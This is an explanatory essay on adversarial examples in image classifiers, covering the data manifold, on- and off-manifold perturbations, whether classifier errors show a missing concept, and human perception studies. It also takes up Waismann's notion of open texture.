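# Off-manifold and on-manifold adversarial examples: what they reveal about learned concepts

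## What are the data manifold, an adversarial example and a learned concept?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made small, deliberate changes so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer, even though a person would see nothing wrong with it. The best-known examples are photographs. A program that labels pictures correctly nearly all the time will label a clear photograph of something else "ostrich" after pixel changes too faint to see. Researchers have studied the effect in neural networks since 2013 and still disagree about what causes it and what it shows. Some argue that a program that makes such errors never learned the concepts people have, only something that happens to agree with them on ordinary pictures. Others argue that the altered pictures are no longer ordinary, so errors on them are weak evidence about what the program learned.

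### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. An image input is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space called the input space. This space contains every possible image of that size, including images with no recognisable content, such as television static.

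A neural network computes a probability for each class at each point of this space, and its label is the most probable class. This divides the whole space into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces between regions make up the decision boundary. The standard set-up has no label for "none of these", so even an image of static gets a class. Training covers very little of the space. Developers show the network some thousands of labelled images, compute which way to adjust its internal weights to reduce its error, adjust them, and repeat. They then measure its accuracy on images held back from training.

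The same calculus can be applied to the pixels. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and image they tried, and called the changed images adversarial examples. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

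*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of how a tiny change to an image can greatly change a model's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average magnitude m. Shifting every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels, so invisible changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the score. Networks are not linear, and later researchers doubt that linearity fully explains adversarial examples, but a one-step attack built on this idea fooled a wide variety of models.

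By convention, attackers keep every colour value within some distance ε of the original, since with no limit they could turn any picture into any other. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values that an ordinary digital image can store. The largest permitted change moves all 3,072 values by the full amount, which is a Euclidean (straight-line) distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. By comparison, two points picked at random from the space of possible images lie about 23 apart.

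The limit is meant to keep the true class fixed. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differed by at least 0.21 in some colour value, nearly seven times the limit of 0.031 (8/255). An attack within the limit therefore cannot turn a dog in the collection into one of the cats in it, though a cat image outside the collection may lie closer. Standard networks still fail completely within this limit. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used a network that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker may use the full limit.

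An *ordinary adversarial example* is a changed input that the classifier gets wrong, although people still see the original class. The only restriction on the change is a limit of this kind.

### The data manifold

Almost all of the input space looks like static. One could choose 3,072 pixel values at random, over and over for a lifetime, without getting a picture of a cat. Photographs occupy a thin and highly organised part of the space, which is usually idealised as a manifold. A manifold is a set that may curve and fold but looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does, and so has a definite number of dimensions.

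Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, study an artificial dataset whose manifold can be described exactly. Each grey-scale picture shows one simple shape, such as a heart, and has 64 by 64 pixels, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The heart pictures differ only in the heart's size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. Because these four numbers specify each heart picture, the heart pictures form a four-dimensional manifold within that space.

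Nobody has a complete list of what varies in real photographs, so the claim that they too lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold is a hypothesis. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) supports it with estimates for seven popular image datasets, including CIFAR-10, all far below the number of pixels. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli estimated the dimension of each CIFAR-10 class in two ways. The first method counts the directions in which the images of a class vary appreciably, and gave about 10. The second uses the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours, which follow a known law on a manifold of given dimension, and gave about 20.

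A class of natural images has roughly 10 to 20 dimensions in a space of 3,072, though the exact figure is unreliable. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, built artificial 70-dimensional data whose amplitudes varied, much as contrast varies between photographs, and a leading estimator returned 22.8. Even if the figure for natural images were too low by the same proportion, the manifold would still have far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

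The set of natural images may also be less regular than the word "manifold" implies. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes that it need not be smooth or have the same number of dimensions everywhere. Each class may have its own manifold, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence for this from several image collections. According to *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026), real images concentrate near such a set, not exactly on it, so "off the manifold" has to mean further from it than natural images usually are.

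At any point on the manifold, *tangent* directions in input space run along the manifold, and *normal* directions are perpendicular to all the tangent ones. The heart pictures have four tangent directions, and a small step in one of them slides, turns or resizes the heart. A step in one of their 4,092 normal directions makes a change that no sliding, turning or resizing could make, such as a faint speckle across the background. If the estimate of 20 dimensions is right, a CIFAR-10 image has 20 tangent directions and 3,052 normal ones, so a perturbation in a random direction would have, on average, less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold.

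### On the manifold and off it

An *off-manifold perturbation* is a change that moves an input away from the data manifold. An *on-manifold adversarial example* is a misclassified input that lies on the manifold, or on some model of it, and whose true class has not changed. The last condition is needed because a path along the manifold can lead from one class to another. For example, a handwritten 5 can be gradually bent into a 6 while remaining a plausible digit at every step, and a classifier that labels the result "6" is correct.

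Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, turned this into a formal condition. Let x be an input with true label y, let x′ be the altered version, and let p be the true distribution from which images and labels come. Then x′ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y, and p(y | x′) > p(k | x′) for every other label k.

The classifier gets x′ wrong, and y is still the most probable class for x′ under the true distribution of images and labels. The second condition doesn't depend on the classifier's prediction or the distance from x to x′.

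The probability p(y | x′) is the share of images like x′ that carry the label y, so it is undefined where the world produces no images like x′. Stutz and colleagues therefore apply the condition only to inputs with non-zero probability and leave a more general definition to later work. Off the manifold, the "true class" has to be defined some other way. In practice, researchers rely either on the judgement of people who look at the picture or on a general assumption that small changes do not alter what a picture shows. Szegedy and colleagues started from this assumption. It is hard to dispute for pictures, but it is an assumption about people and pictures that does not follow from the data distribution.

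Ordinary adversarial examples can lie on or off the manifold, but Stutz and colleagues give a reason to expect them off it. A well-trained classifier makes hardly any errors along the manifold near a typical image, so its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is close to zero and nearly flat there. A small step in a tangent direction therefore changes the loss very little. The direction in which the loss climbs fastest must then be perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows it leaves the manifold. This argument doesn't apply where the classifier errs on the manifold, because the loss there is not flat. But the prediction held for artificial images of letters, for which the manifold is known. The point on the manifold nearest to an adversarial example was almost always the original image, as expected if the attack moved perpendicular to the manifold. *GeoDetect*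 (2026) reports a similar finding for CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of features. Adversarial images have more of their energy in directions where clean images usually have little, although these are directions in CLIP's feature space, not in pixel space.

### Three things "concept" can mean

Someone who asks whether a classifier has learned the concept of a bird may be asking about any of three things.

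They may mean the natural images that the classifier labels "bird". Test accuracy measures fairly directly how well this concept agrees with the one people used to label the images. If a network is right on 94.78% of new photographs, the two concepts agree closely in this sense.

They may instead mean all the points in the input space that the classifier labels "bird", whether or not any camera could produce them. Test accuracy measures very little of this larger set, because natural images are such a small part of the space. Salvatore and colleagues explored it by sampling inputs that the network just mentioned confidently puts in a chosen class. They repeatedly started from random static and adjusted the pixels until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. The resulting inputs look like noise to a person. As a set, they had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared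 with about 10 for the natural images of a class by the same measure.

Or they may mean the features inside the network that produce the label. A classifier might rely on beaks and wings, or on a fine texture that happens to appear with birds in photographs. Zack M. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* summarises work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues on patterns like that texture, which predict the class well even though people do not notice them.

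Two classifiers may agree on every photograph ever taken and still disagree about most of the input space, because the labels on photographs don't determine the labels on other inputs. Classifiers that agree on every possible input may still compute their labels differently. *Learned concept*, used without qualification, will mean the set of inputs that a classifier assigns to a class. It will often matter whether that set includes only natural inputs or is drawn from the whole input space.

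### The concept-divergence argument

Goodfellow and colleagues drew a strong conclusion from adversarial examples early on. Classifiers with excellent test scores, they wrote, are "not learning the true underlying concepts" and amount to a Potemkin village, a fine front with nothing behind it. Davis gives the worry a more exact shape. People may think they have trained a machine to recognise birds when it has in fact learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace", one that takes in many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds. (Davis is not a pessimist about this, and the essay ends by suggesting that better training may iron the squiggles out.)

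Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs as follows.

1. Take a photograph of a bird that a classifier labels correctly, and a copy altered within the usual limit. By the human concept, both are pictures of a bird, and no competent viewer would hesitate.
2. The classifier labels the copy "bicycle", with high confidence.
3. So the set of inputs that the classifier labels "bird" is not the set that the human concept picks out.
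4. The mismatch is not a stray slip. Nearly every image has such a copy close by, and the classifier also accepts vast numbers of inputs that nobody would call birds.
5. The classifier has therefore learned a different concept, which coincides with the human one on natural images.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, because occasional errors don't show that a viewer lacks a concept. Someone who mistakes a heron for a stork at dusk can still have the concept of a heron. Adversarial errors are stronger evidence because they surround almost every image. They also don't seem to be accidents of a single training run, since Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples also fool networks trained on entirely different images. Among the small digit classifiers they compared, 2% to 87% of one network's adversarial examples fooled another, depending on the networks.

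The argument requires "concept" to mean a set of inputs across the whole input space. It shows little if concepts cover only natural images, because the fifth step grants that the two concepts coincide on those, and an altered copy that has left the manifold is not a natural image. (A misclassified copy still on the manifold would be a natural image, and would count against the classifier even in this narrower sense.) The argument also shows little about internal features. If two systems label some input differently, something inside them must differ, but they might differ in how they handle strange inputs and not in the features they use to recognize an ordinary bird.

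The argument also assumes, in its first step, that there is a definite answer to whether the human concept "bird" applies to the altered copy. Its third step treats the classifier's failure to match that answer as a failure to learn the concept. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves located the problem at points "that do not have high probability in the data distribution", and critics of the argument reply that natural images never determined how a classifier should label such points.

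## Why might an error off the manifold not count against a learned concept?

The critics accept that classifiers mislabel altered photographs that people still recognise, but they dispute that these errors show a concept is missing. Their argument has three premises.

1. The labelled images that define a task fix the correct label only on the data manifold.
2. Ordinary adversarial perturbations carry an image off the manifold.
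3. An error shows that a learner has missed a concept only if there was a right answer, and one that the learner could fairly have been expected to give.

If all three premises hold, errors on ordinary adversarial examples don't show that a classifier has missed the concept. But the third premise contains more than one condition, and people who give the reply don't all rely on the same one.

### Three versions of the reply

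The strongest version of this argument holds that inputs off the manifold have no right answer. Someone who has learned chess on the usual board cannot be wrong about how a pawn captures on a board of hexagons, because the rules of ordinary chess don't cover that board. Kindermans and Staats take this view of the artificial pictures they study in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022). They write that the true boundary between the classes "is not defined in pixel space", because each picture's label comes from the numbers that generated it. The formal condition of Stutz and colleagues has the same consequence, since it assigns no true class to an image that the world never produces.

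But an image can lack a label in this technical sense and still plainly be a picture of a bird. *MagNet* (2017), a paper on defending classifiers, defines the correct answer using a "ground-truth classifier" that represents the prevailing human judgement. This classifier assigns every possible image either one of the classes or ⊥, which means that the image is unlikely to have come from the process that generates the task's data. Television static clearly gets ⊥. For a photograph of a bird with invisible changes, the two parts of the definition conflict, because the process would hardly ever produce that exact image, yet people would judge it to be a bird. The claim that there is no right answer is therefore least plausible for the near-copies of photographs with which the concept-divergence argument begins.

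This excuse is stronger for static, since a standard classifier has no label for ⊥. But it is still incomplete, because the network could spread its probability evenly over the classes. The noise-like inputs that Salvatore and colleagues collected all received more than 90% confidence, whereas networks that resist adversarial examples typically give only 60% to 70% to real photographs they label correctly.

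A more modest version of the argument is that the altered photograph has a right answer, "bird", but the training data contained no evidence of it. Two classifiers can both fit the labels on natural images even if one classifies the altered copy as a bird and the other as a bicycle. A diagram in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows the simplest case. All the data lie on one line in a plane, and two straight decision boundaries cross that line between the two classes. Both boundaries classify every data point correctly, but they can classify a point off the line differently. On this version, a wrong answer reflects missing information, and the argument doesn't depend on what concepts really are.

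A defender of the third version concedes still more, accepting that there is a right answer and that a good learner might have worked it out, but calls the error excusable, like a birdwatcher's failure to recognise a robin under a red lamp. The word "excusable" comes from Kindermans and Staats, who use it more strictly. They excuse an error if the picture lies close to the true boundary between the classes, where people find it hard too. Ordinary adversarial examples don't meet this standard, because they turn up almost everywhere and many are obvious mistakes. The excuse would have to be that the conditions were abnormal, but they were not abnormal for a human viewer, to whom the picture looks the same as before. If the excuse applies to the classifier but not to the viewer, then the two differ in the way the concept-divergence argument was meant to show.

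The no-evidence version has the firmest footing, because its central claim is a mathematical one.

### A linear example

Take two training points in a plane, (1, 0) with the label "plus" and (−1, 0) with the label "minus". The data manifold is the horizontal axis, where x₂ = 0. The classifier's answer is the sign of

x₁ + a·x₂,

where a is a weight that training can adjust. At both points the second term is zero, so every value of a gives a perfect score. It would also do so on any number of further points from the axis.

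Training leaves a at whichever of these values it started with. It adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in that weight would alter the loss. Changing a alters the score in proportion to x₂, which is zero for all the data, so the adjustment to a is zero at every step.

The decision boundary is the line x₁ + a·x₂ = 0, and its distance from either training point is

1/√(1 + a²).

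With a = 0, the boundary is vertical and the distance is 1, so the shortest route to a different label leads halfway to the other training point. With a ≈ 9.95, the boundary is nearly parallel to the manifold and the distance is 0.1. The point on the boundary nearest to (1, 0) is then about (0.99, −0.0995). About 99% of the squared length of the step from (1, 0) to that point is in the normal direction, so an attacker looking for the smallest change that produces an error would move almost straight off the manifold.

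With many dimensions, the boundary can be just as close without any single weight being as large as 9.95, which is about ten times the weight on x₁. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,052 normal directions has a weight of 0.18, the squares of these weights add up to about 98.9, almost the same as 9.95², and the distance to the boundary is again about 0.1. Each normal coordinate then has to change by only about 0.0018 to reach the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues described this accumulation of tiny effects, but here it is confined to directions in which the data cannot correct the weights.

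The example shows only what the data permit, not what training produces. It fixes the weight on x₁ at 1. If training could change that weight too, it would increase it, because larger scores of the right sign lower the loss. The boundary depends only on the ratio of the weights, so it would rotate back towards the vertical. But *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that standard training leaves some simple neural networks vulnerable to small perturbations normal to the data subspace.

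Natural images also lie only near their manifold, so x₂ would rarely be exactly zero. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016), which introduced this way of thinking about the problem, works out the effect of a little variation. In its example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth of that in another. Tilting the boundary towards the second direction from 9 degrees to 81 shrinks distances to the boundary to roughly a sixth of what they were, but changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, so accuracy on a test set would barely change.

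Tanay and Griffin, however, treat such a tilt as a fault in the classifier. They trained support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, with different amounts of regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights. When the regularisation was too weak, the classifier fitted accidental variation in directions where the data hardly varied, and the boundary tilted sharply. They regard the strongest adversarial examples as a symptom of this overfitting. Data that vary slightly in a direction contain a little evidence about it, and a classifier that tilts has handled that evidence badly. The claim that the data contain no evidence about a direction is strictly true only if they don't vary in that direction at all.

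### The same freedom on a curved manifold

The manifold of natural images is curved, if it exists, and networks are not linear. A theorem in Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, extends the point to this case. Let S be a smooth manifold inside a larger input space, and let f be any smooth function on S, such as a classifier's score for "bird". At each point x of S choose a vector v(x) normal to S, subject to a technical condition on how these vectors vary from point to point. Then there is a smooth function F on the whole space such that, for every x on S,

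F(x) = f(x) and ∇F(x) = ∇f(x) + v(x).

The gradient ∇F gives the direction in which the score rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The score's values on the manifold determine the gradient's tangent part, ∇f, but leave its normal part unconstrained. One could therefore give a classifier steep slopes leading off the manifold, or none, without changing its answer to any natural input.

Anders and colleagues wanted to show that people can falsify the "explanations" that software computes from a model's gradients. In one of their examples, a bank scores loan applicants by 0.9 times gender (coded 1 for men and −1 for women) plus 0.1 times income, which is plainly discriminatory. Suppose the bank also records tax, and tax is always 0.4 times income. Then 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this to the score without changing any decision. The gradient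 now gives enormous weight to income and tax, so gender looks negligible.

The altered score also has adversarial examples. If a form overstates the tax by 0.01 in the bank's units, the score drops by 10, while the whole difference between a man and a woman is 1.8. No honestly completed form looks like this, so the bank would never discover the problem from its records. Yet a form with a tiny error still has a right answer.

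Because the two classifiers agree everywhere on the manifold, they have the same loss on the training data and on any test data from the manifold. Collecting more natural images would not distinguish them, as it eventually would if the problem were an ordinary shortage of data.

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, restate the theorem in a form that makes the mechanism clearer. There is a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold and has the chosen normal gradients there, so adding it to any score leaves the score on natural inputs unchanged. They describe this as a variant of a well-known lemma in differential geometry. However, they caution that the theorem guarantees only that such a function exists among all smooth functions. It doesn't follow that a trained network behaves arbitrarily off the manifold, because what it can represent,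 the tendencies of the optimisation process and any explicit regularisation all constrain it there.

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often fool networks trained on different images, which supports the caution. If chance alone determined how each network behaves off the manifold, a perturbation designed for one should have little effect on another, so there must be a common cause. If that cause is the design of the networks or the training method, the first premise survives. But if the networks have all learned a real regularity in the images, the labels on natural images constrain their behavior further off the manifold than the reply allows.

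### Do ordinary adversarial examples really leave the manifold?

The second premise is easy to defend for some datasets. It held for the artificial letters of Stutz and colleagues. In the handwritten characters they also used, certain background pixels have the same value in every image, so a perturbation that changes one of them produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution.

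No particular pixels mark a photograph as off the manifold. Kindermans and Staats call it "incredibly hard" to decide whether a natural image is on the manifold, and point out that different lenses distort images in different ways and that compression adds artefacts. One camera might record a faint pattern that another never would. Kindermans and Staats also note that defences based on the idea that adversarial examples lie off the manifold have a poor record. This is weak evidence against that idea, since such a defence may fail only because it models the manifold badly.

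In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) still assume that standard attacks drift off the manifold into regions where the boundaries of different models agree less. They use this assumption to explain why an attack designed on one model often fails on another.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, are more doubtful. In one experiment they ranked directions in pixel space by how much the CIFAR-10 images of a class vary along them, then attacked an ordinary network with perturbations confined to the top or bottom 500. The network's accuracy fell from about 92% on unaltered images to 12% when the perturbations used the directions of greatest variation, and to 22% when they used the directions of least variation. If the directions of greatest variation approximate the manifold,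 attacks along it succeed more often than attacks away from it.

A flat subspace only loosely approximates the manifold of natural images. A curved surface with few dimensions can extend in many directions, just as a coiled wire is one-dimensional but extends through three-dimensional space. Melamed and colleagues needed 216 directions to capture 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, whereas estimates for the dimension of a class are around 10 to 20. A step within Xiao and colleagues' 500 directions can easily leave a 20-dimensional manifold. Their result is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples occur only along directions in which images hardly vary, but it leaves open whether the altered images were natural.

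Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites an attack on an artificial dataset of spheres that found some in regions dense with data. The argument that off-manifold errors don't count against a learned concept can therefore assume only that *ordinary* adversarial examples usually lie off the manifold, not that all of them do. This is plausible for photographs, but nobody can check it directly without a description of the manifold.

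### What off-manifold errors test instead

Even if all three premises are true, off-manifold errors are still evidence of how the learner extrapolates. Many functions fit the training data, and these errors depend on which one training selects.

In the linear example, suppose training includes a common form of regularisation that multiplies a by 0.999 at every step. After 4,600 steps, a has shrunk from 9.95 to about 0.1 and the distance to the boundary has grown from 0.1 to 0.995, but the data and the accuracy on them have not changed. A small starting value for a would have had the same effect.

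Melamed and colleagues tried the second remedy on a three-layer network, using handwritten digits projected onto a flat 32-dimensional subspace. When they reduced the starting weights of the first layer, an attacker restricted to directions perpendicular to the subspace needed larger perturbations to change the label, while an attacker restricted to the subspace needed perturbations of almost the same size as before. Robustness off the manifold therefore depended on a setting chosen before the network had seen any data.

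This supports the reply, but it also exposes the reply to an objection, because some extrapolations are more reasonable than others. Melamed and colleagues call it especially undesirable for a normal perturbation to change a label, since it brings the input no closer to any example of another class. On a flat manifold this follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If x and z are two points on the manifold and v is a perturbation normal to it, then

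|x + v − z|² = |x − z|² + |v|².

If a perturbation v is perpendicular to a flat manifold of natural images, it increases the squared distance to every natural image by the same amount, |v|², so the nearest image stays the nearest. A learner that copied the label of the nearest training image would therefore never change its answer. On a curved manifold this holds only approximately, and only for small perturbations. The nearest-image learner has no more data than a neural network, but differs in assuming that nearby inputs belong to the same class.

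Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it would be irrational for a classifier to respond to differences smaller than one of the 255 steps of a digital image, because the camera discards them. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 makes larger changes, so this argument does not cover it. Treating its results as errors depends on the broader assumption that the human labeller is continuous almost everywhere, so that sufficiently similar inputs nearly always get the same label. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) identifies this as an implicit premise of most earlier work. Adversarial training builds the same assumption into the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues describe it as replacing the human labeller with a rule that "copies labels from nearby points".

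Whether a lack of evidence off the manifold excuses the error depends on what a learner can be expected to assume. If labels are the only evidence, the training data didn't determine the right answer for the altered bird. If a learner should also assume that tiny changes rarely matter, the network had enough to get the answer right. Even then, its failure is hardly specific to birds, since the CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues attacked failed on all ten classes alike. A single fault in how the network extrapolates would explain that pattern more simply than ten separately misunderstood concepts.

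## Do human concepts apply to images off the manifold?

Even if labels on natural images don't determine how a classifier should label other images, those other images may still have correct labels. People still call a photograph of a bird a bird after an attacker has altered it, and that judgement is the only reason to count the classifier's answer, "bicycle", as an error. If the human concept of a bird applied only to images on the data manifold, an altered photograph off the manifold would be neither a bird nor a non-bird, and nobody could say that the classifier was wrong.

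Even researchers who place adversarial examples off the manifold rely on the judgement that human concepts still apply to them. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) assumes that adversarial images do not lie on the manifold and, in the same section, states that people will still classify them correctly. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) describe adversarial examples as "pseudo-images" that a network recognises as cats or guacamole although they look like neither. Yet when they discuss training on such images, they call the original labels "visually correct", meaning that an altered image of a cat still looks like a cat even when a network classifies it as guacamole.

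*OMG-ATTACK* (2023), a paper on generating on-manifold attacks, defines the manifold of a class as the set of all images that a perfect classifier would put in that class. This definition makes it trivially true that no concept applies off the manifold, since an image outside every class's manifold belongs to no class. But it also puts an altered photograph that people still see as a bird on the manifold, so the claim can no longer excuse a classifier's mistakes on such images, as it was supposed to.

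*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an oracle that, like the ground-truth classifier in *MagNet*, gives every possible input either a class or ⊥. Unlike that classifier, the oracle returns ⊥ only for inputs that people cannot label, so the images a task can produce are only some of the images that have labels. The paper notes that datasets are often cleaned up and standardised. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, contains only centred, straightened digits, but a tilted 7 in the corner of the picture is still a 7.

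### A faintly noisy cat

A CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat has 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. If each value can go up by one, go down by one, or stay the same, and none starts at 0 or 255, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. No viewer would notice the changes, so people would call every one of these images a cat.

The general argument is short. Let C be the set of images that people call cats, and let x be a photograph in C. Suppose there is some δ greater than zero such that people accept every image whose colour values all lie within δ of those of x. Then C contains a 3,072-dimensional cube centred on x, with sides of length 2δ. The cube extends at least δ from x in every direction, whether tangent or normal to the manifold. The human set of cat images therefore has as many dimensions as the input space, even if natural photographs of cats have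 only 10 or 20. (Those low estimates describe the photographs, so they don't measure the human concept.)

A set can have as many dimensions as the space around it and still fill very little of that space. A sheet of paper has three dimensions but takes up little of the room it is in, and the one-step copies of the cat make up about one part in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible images. The argument shows that the human concept extends past the manifold in every direction, but not how far.

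A camera's own noise can shift colour values by a step, so a defender of the "no concept" claim may object that these copies haven't left the manifold in any useful sense. But people tolerate much larger changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues adversarially altered photographs by up to 16 steps, twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10, and asked people to classify them one at a time. People made relatively few errors. So people do apply their concepts to images off the manifold, unless ordinary attacks on photographs never leave it, in which case there are no off-manifold errors for the defender to excuse.

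### Is the label only a convention?

The defender can reply that researchers seldom ask people to label the altered images. They generate thousands of them and give each the label of the original photograph, assuming that such small changes don't change the class. Davis points out in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a computer cannot check this assumption. It can search for inputs that raise the loss, but people have to decide which of those inputs look normal.

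Tramèr and colleagues showed that the assumption can fail. They looked for *invariance-based* adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that people see a different class but the classifier's output stays the same. Their program took an MNIST digit and searched the training images for the closest one of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moved the original towards that image, with a fixed limit on either the number of pixels changed or how far each pixel could change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

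Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled a digit gave it the same new class. The version that limited how many pixels could change succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, and the successful attacks changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels. When each pixel could change by up to 40% of the range from black to white, the program's changes succeeded on 37% of digits and the hand-made changes on 88%.

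These results exposed a limitation of one classifier's mathematical guarantee. Its developers had proved that it labeled at least 87% of test digits correctly and would keep those labels under any change within 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep the original digit's label even when people no longer saw that digit.

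A limit of 0.4 is nearly thirteen times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, and strokes on a plain background are easier to redraw than photographs. But even for photographs, the usual limit of eight steps is only two or three times smaller than changes that can mislead people. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding by Sharif and colleagues that changes of 25 steps can reliably fool people who label CIFAR-10 images, and another by Co and colleagues that 16 steps can be enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Davis also describes changes, found with adversarially trained networks, that alter what people see.

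A better measure of distance would not remove the need to ask people. Suppose a measure matched human labels perfectly, so that every image was closer to all the images of its own class than to any image of another class. We could then classify every image with only one labelled example of each class, by copying the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

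The defender is therefore right that nearness is a convention and can mislead, but this doesn't support the claim that human concepts apply only on the manifold. Researchers use nearness as an easier substitute for asking people, who can answer when asked. Tramèr and colleagues could show that nearness misleads only because people agreed on how to label altered digits, many of which MNIST might not contain even if it were infinitely large.

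### Do people look through the noise?

Perhaps people don't really apply the concept "bird" to the altered image. They may see through the noise to the photograph underneath and apply the concept to that. One can write this as

label(x) = c(π(x)),

where π(x) is the natural image that people mentally recover from x, and c is a concept defined only for natural images. A network might then have learned c perfectly well and lack only π, the ability to discard irrelevant noise.

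This suggestion changes the explanation for the classifier's failure, but it doesn't confine the human concept to the manifold. If a learned concept is the set of inputs that someone assigns to a class, then the human concept is given by the full function c(π(x)), which is defined wherever people can recover a natural image. Whether the mind computes this in one stage or two is a question about internal features. A classifier without π still draws the boundary of "bird" in a different place than people do, though the reason may be unrelated to birds.

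It also isn't clear that people discard the noise completely. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) suggest that people may miss the faintest perturbations because of the limits of their eyesight, not because of the concepts they use to recognise objects. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel value on a monitor. On this view, people and networks label these images differently partly because the networks receive information that people can't see.

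Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether small perturbations affect people. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph, side by side and with no time limit. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be altered to make networks more likely to answer "cat", and the other to make them more likely to answer "truck". In some blocks of trials people had to pick the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. Both kinds of block used the same pairs, so people couldn't score above chance by always picking the sharper or less distorted copy.

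People tended to make the choice that the networks' answers predicted, and did so more often as the perturbations grew. With changes of only two steps, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, a small but statistically reliable increase over the 50% expected from guessing. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the perturbations made that choice on 85.3%. The question put to people was also odd, because neither picture was of a cat.

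This is evidence against a π that removes all trace of the perturbation. Some of the signal that changes the network's output also affects human judgement, but people give it very little weight compared with the visible omelette, whereas a network can weight it above everything else. The difference between people and networks looks more like one of weighting than of which images the word "cat" could apply to.

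The limits of human eyesight can't explain every disagreement between people and networks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point to attacks that change an object's colours or turn it to an unusual angle. People see these changes clearly but ignore them when they name the object.

### Where judgement gives out

The defender's case is stronger further from the manifold, where there may be no photograph for people to recover. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a general form of this problem in 1945. He wrote that most empirical concepts "are not delimited in all possible directions", a feature he called *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a predicate as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor the facts about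 the object settle whether the predicate applies.

Waismann imagined a cat in the next room that someone sees, strokes and hears purr. If it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, would it still be a cat, or a new species? Nothing English speakers have said or done settles the question, because they have never had to deal with such an animal.

Open texture differs from vagueness. If someone gradually fades a photograph of a cat into static, there is no obvious point at which it stops being a picture of a cat. That is vagueness, and a rule can reduce it, for example by counting an image as a cat if 70% of viewers call it one. Open texture means that however precise the rules become, there can always be another case that nobody had in mind when making them.

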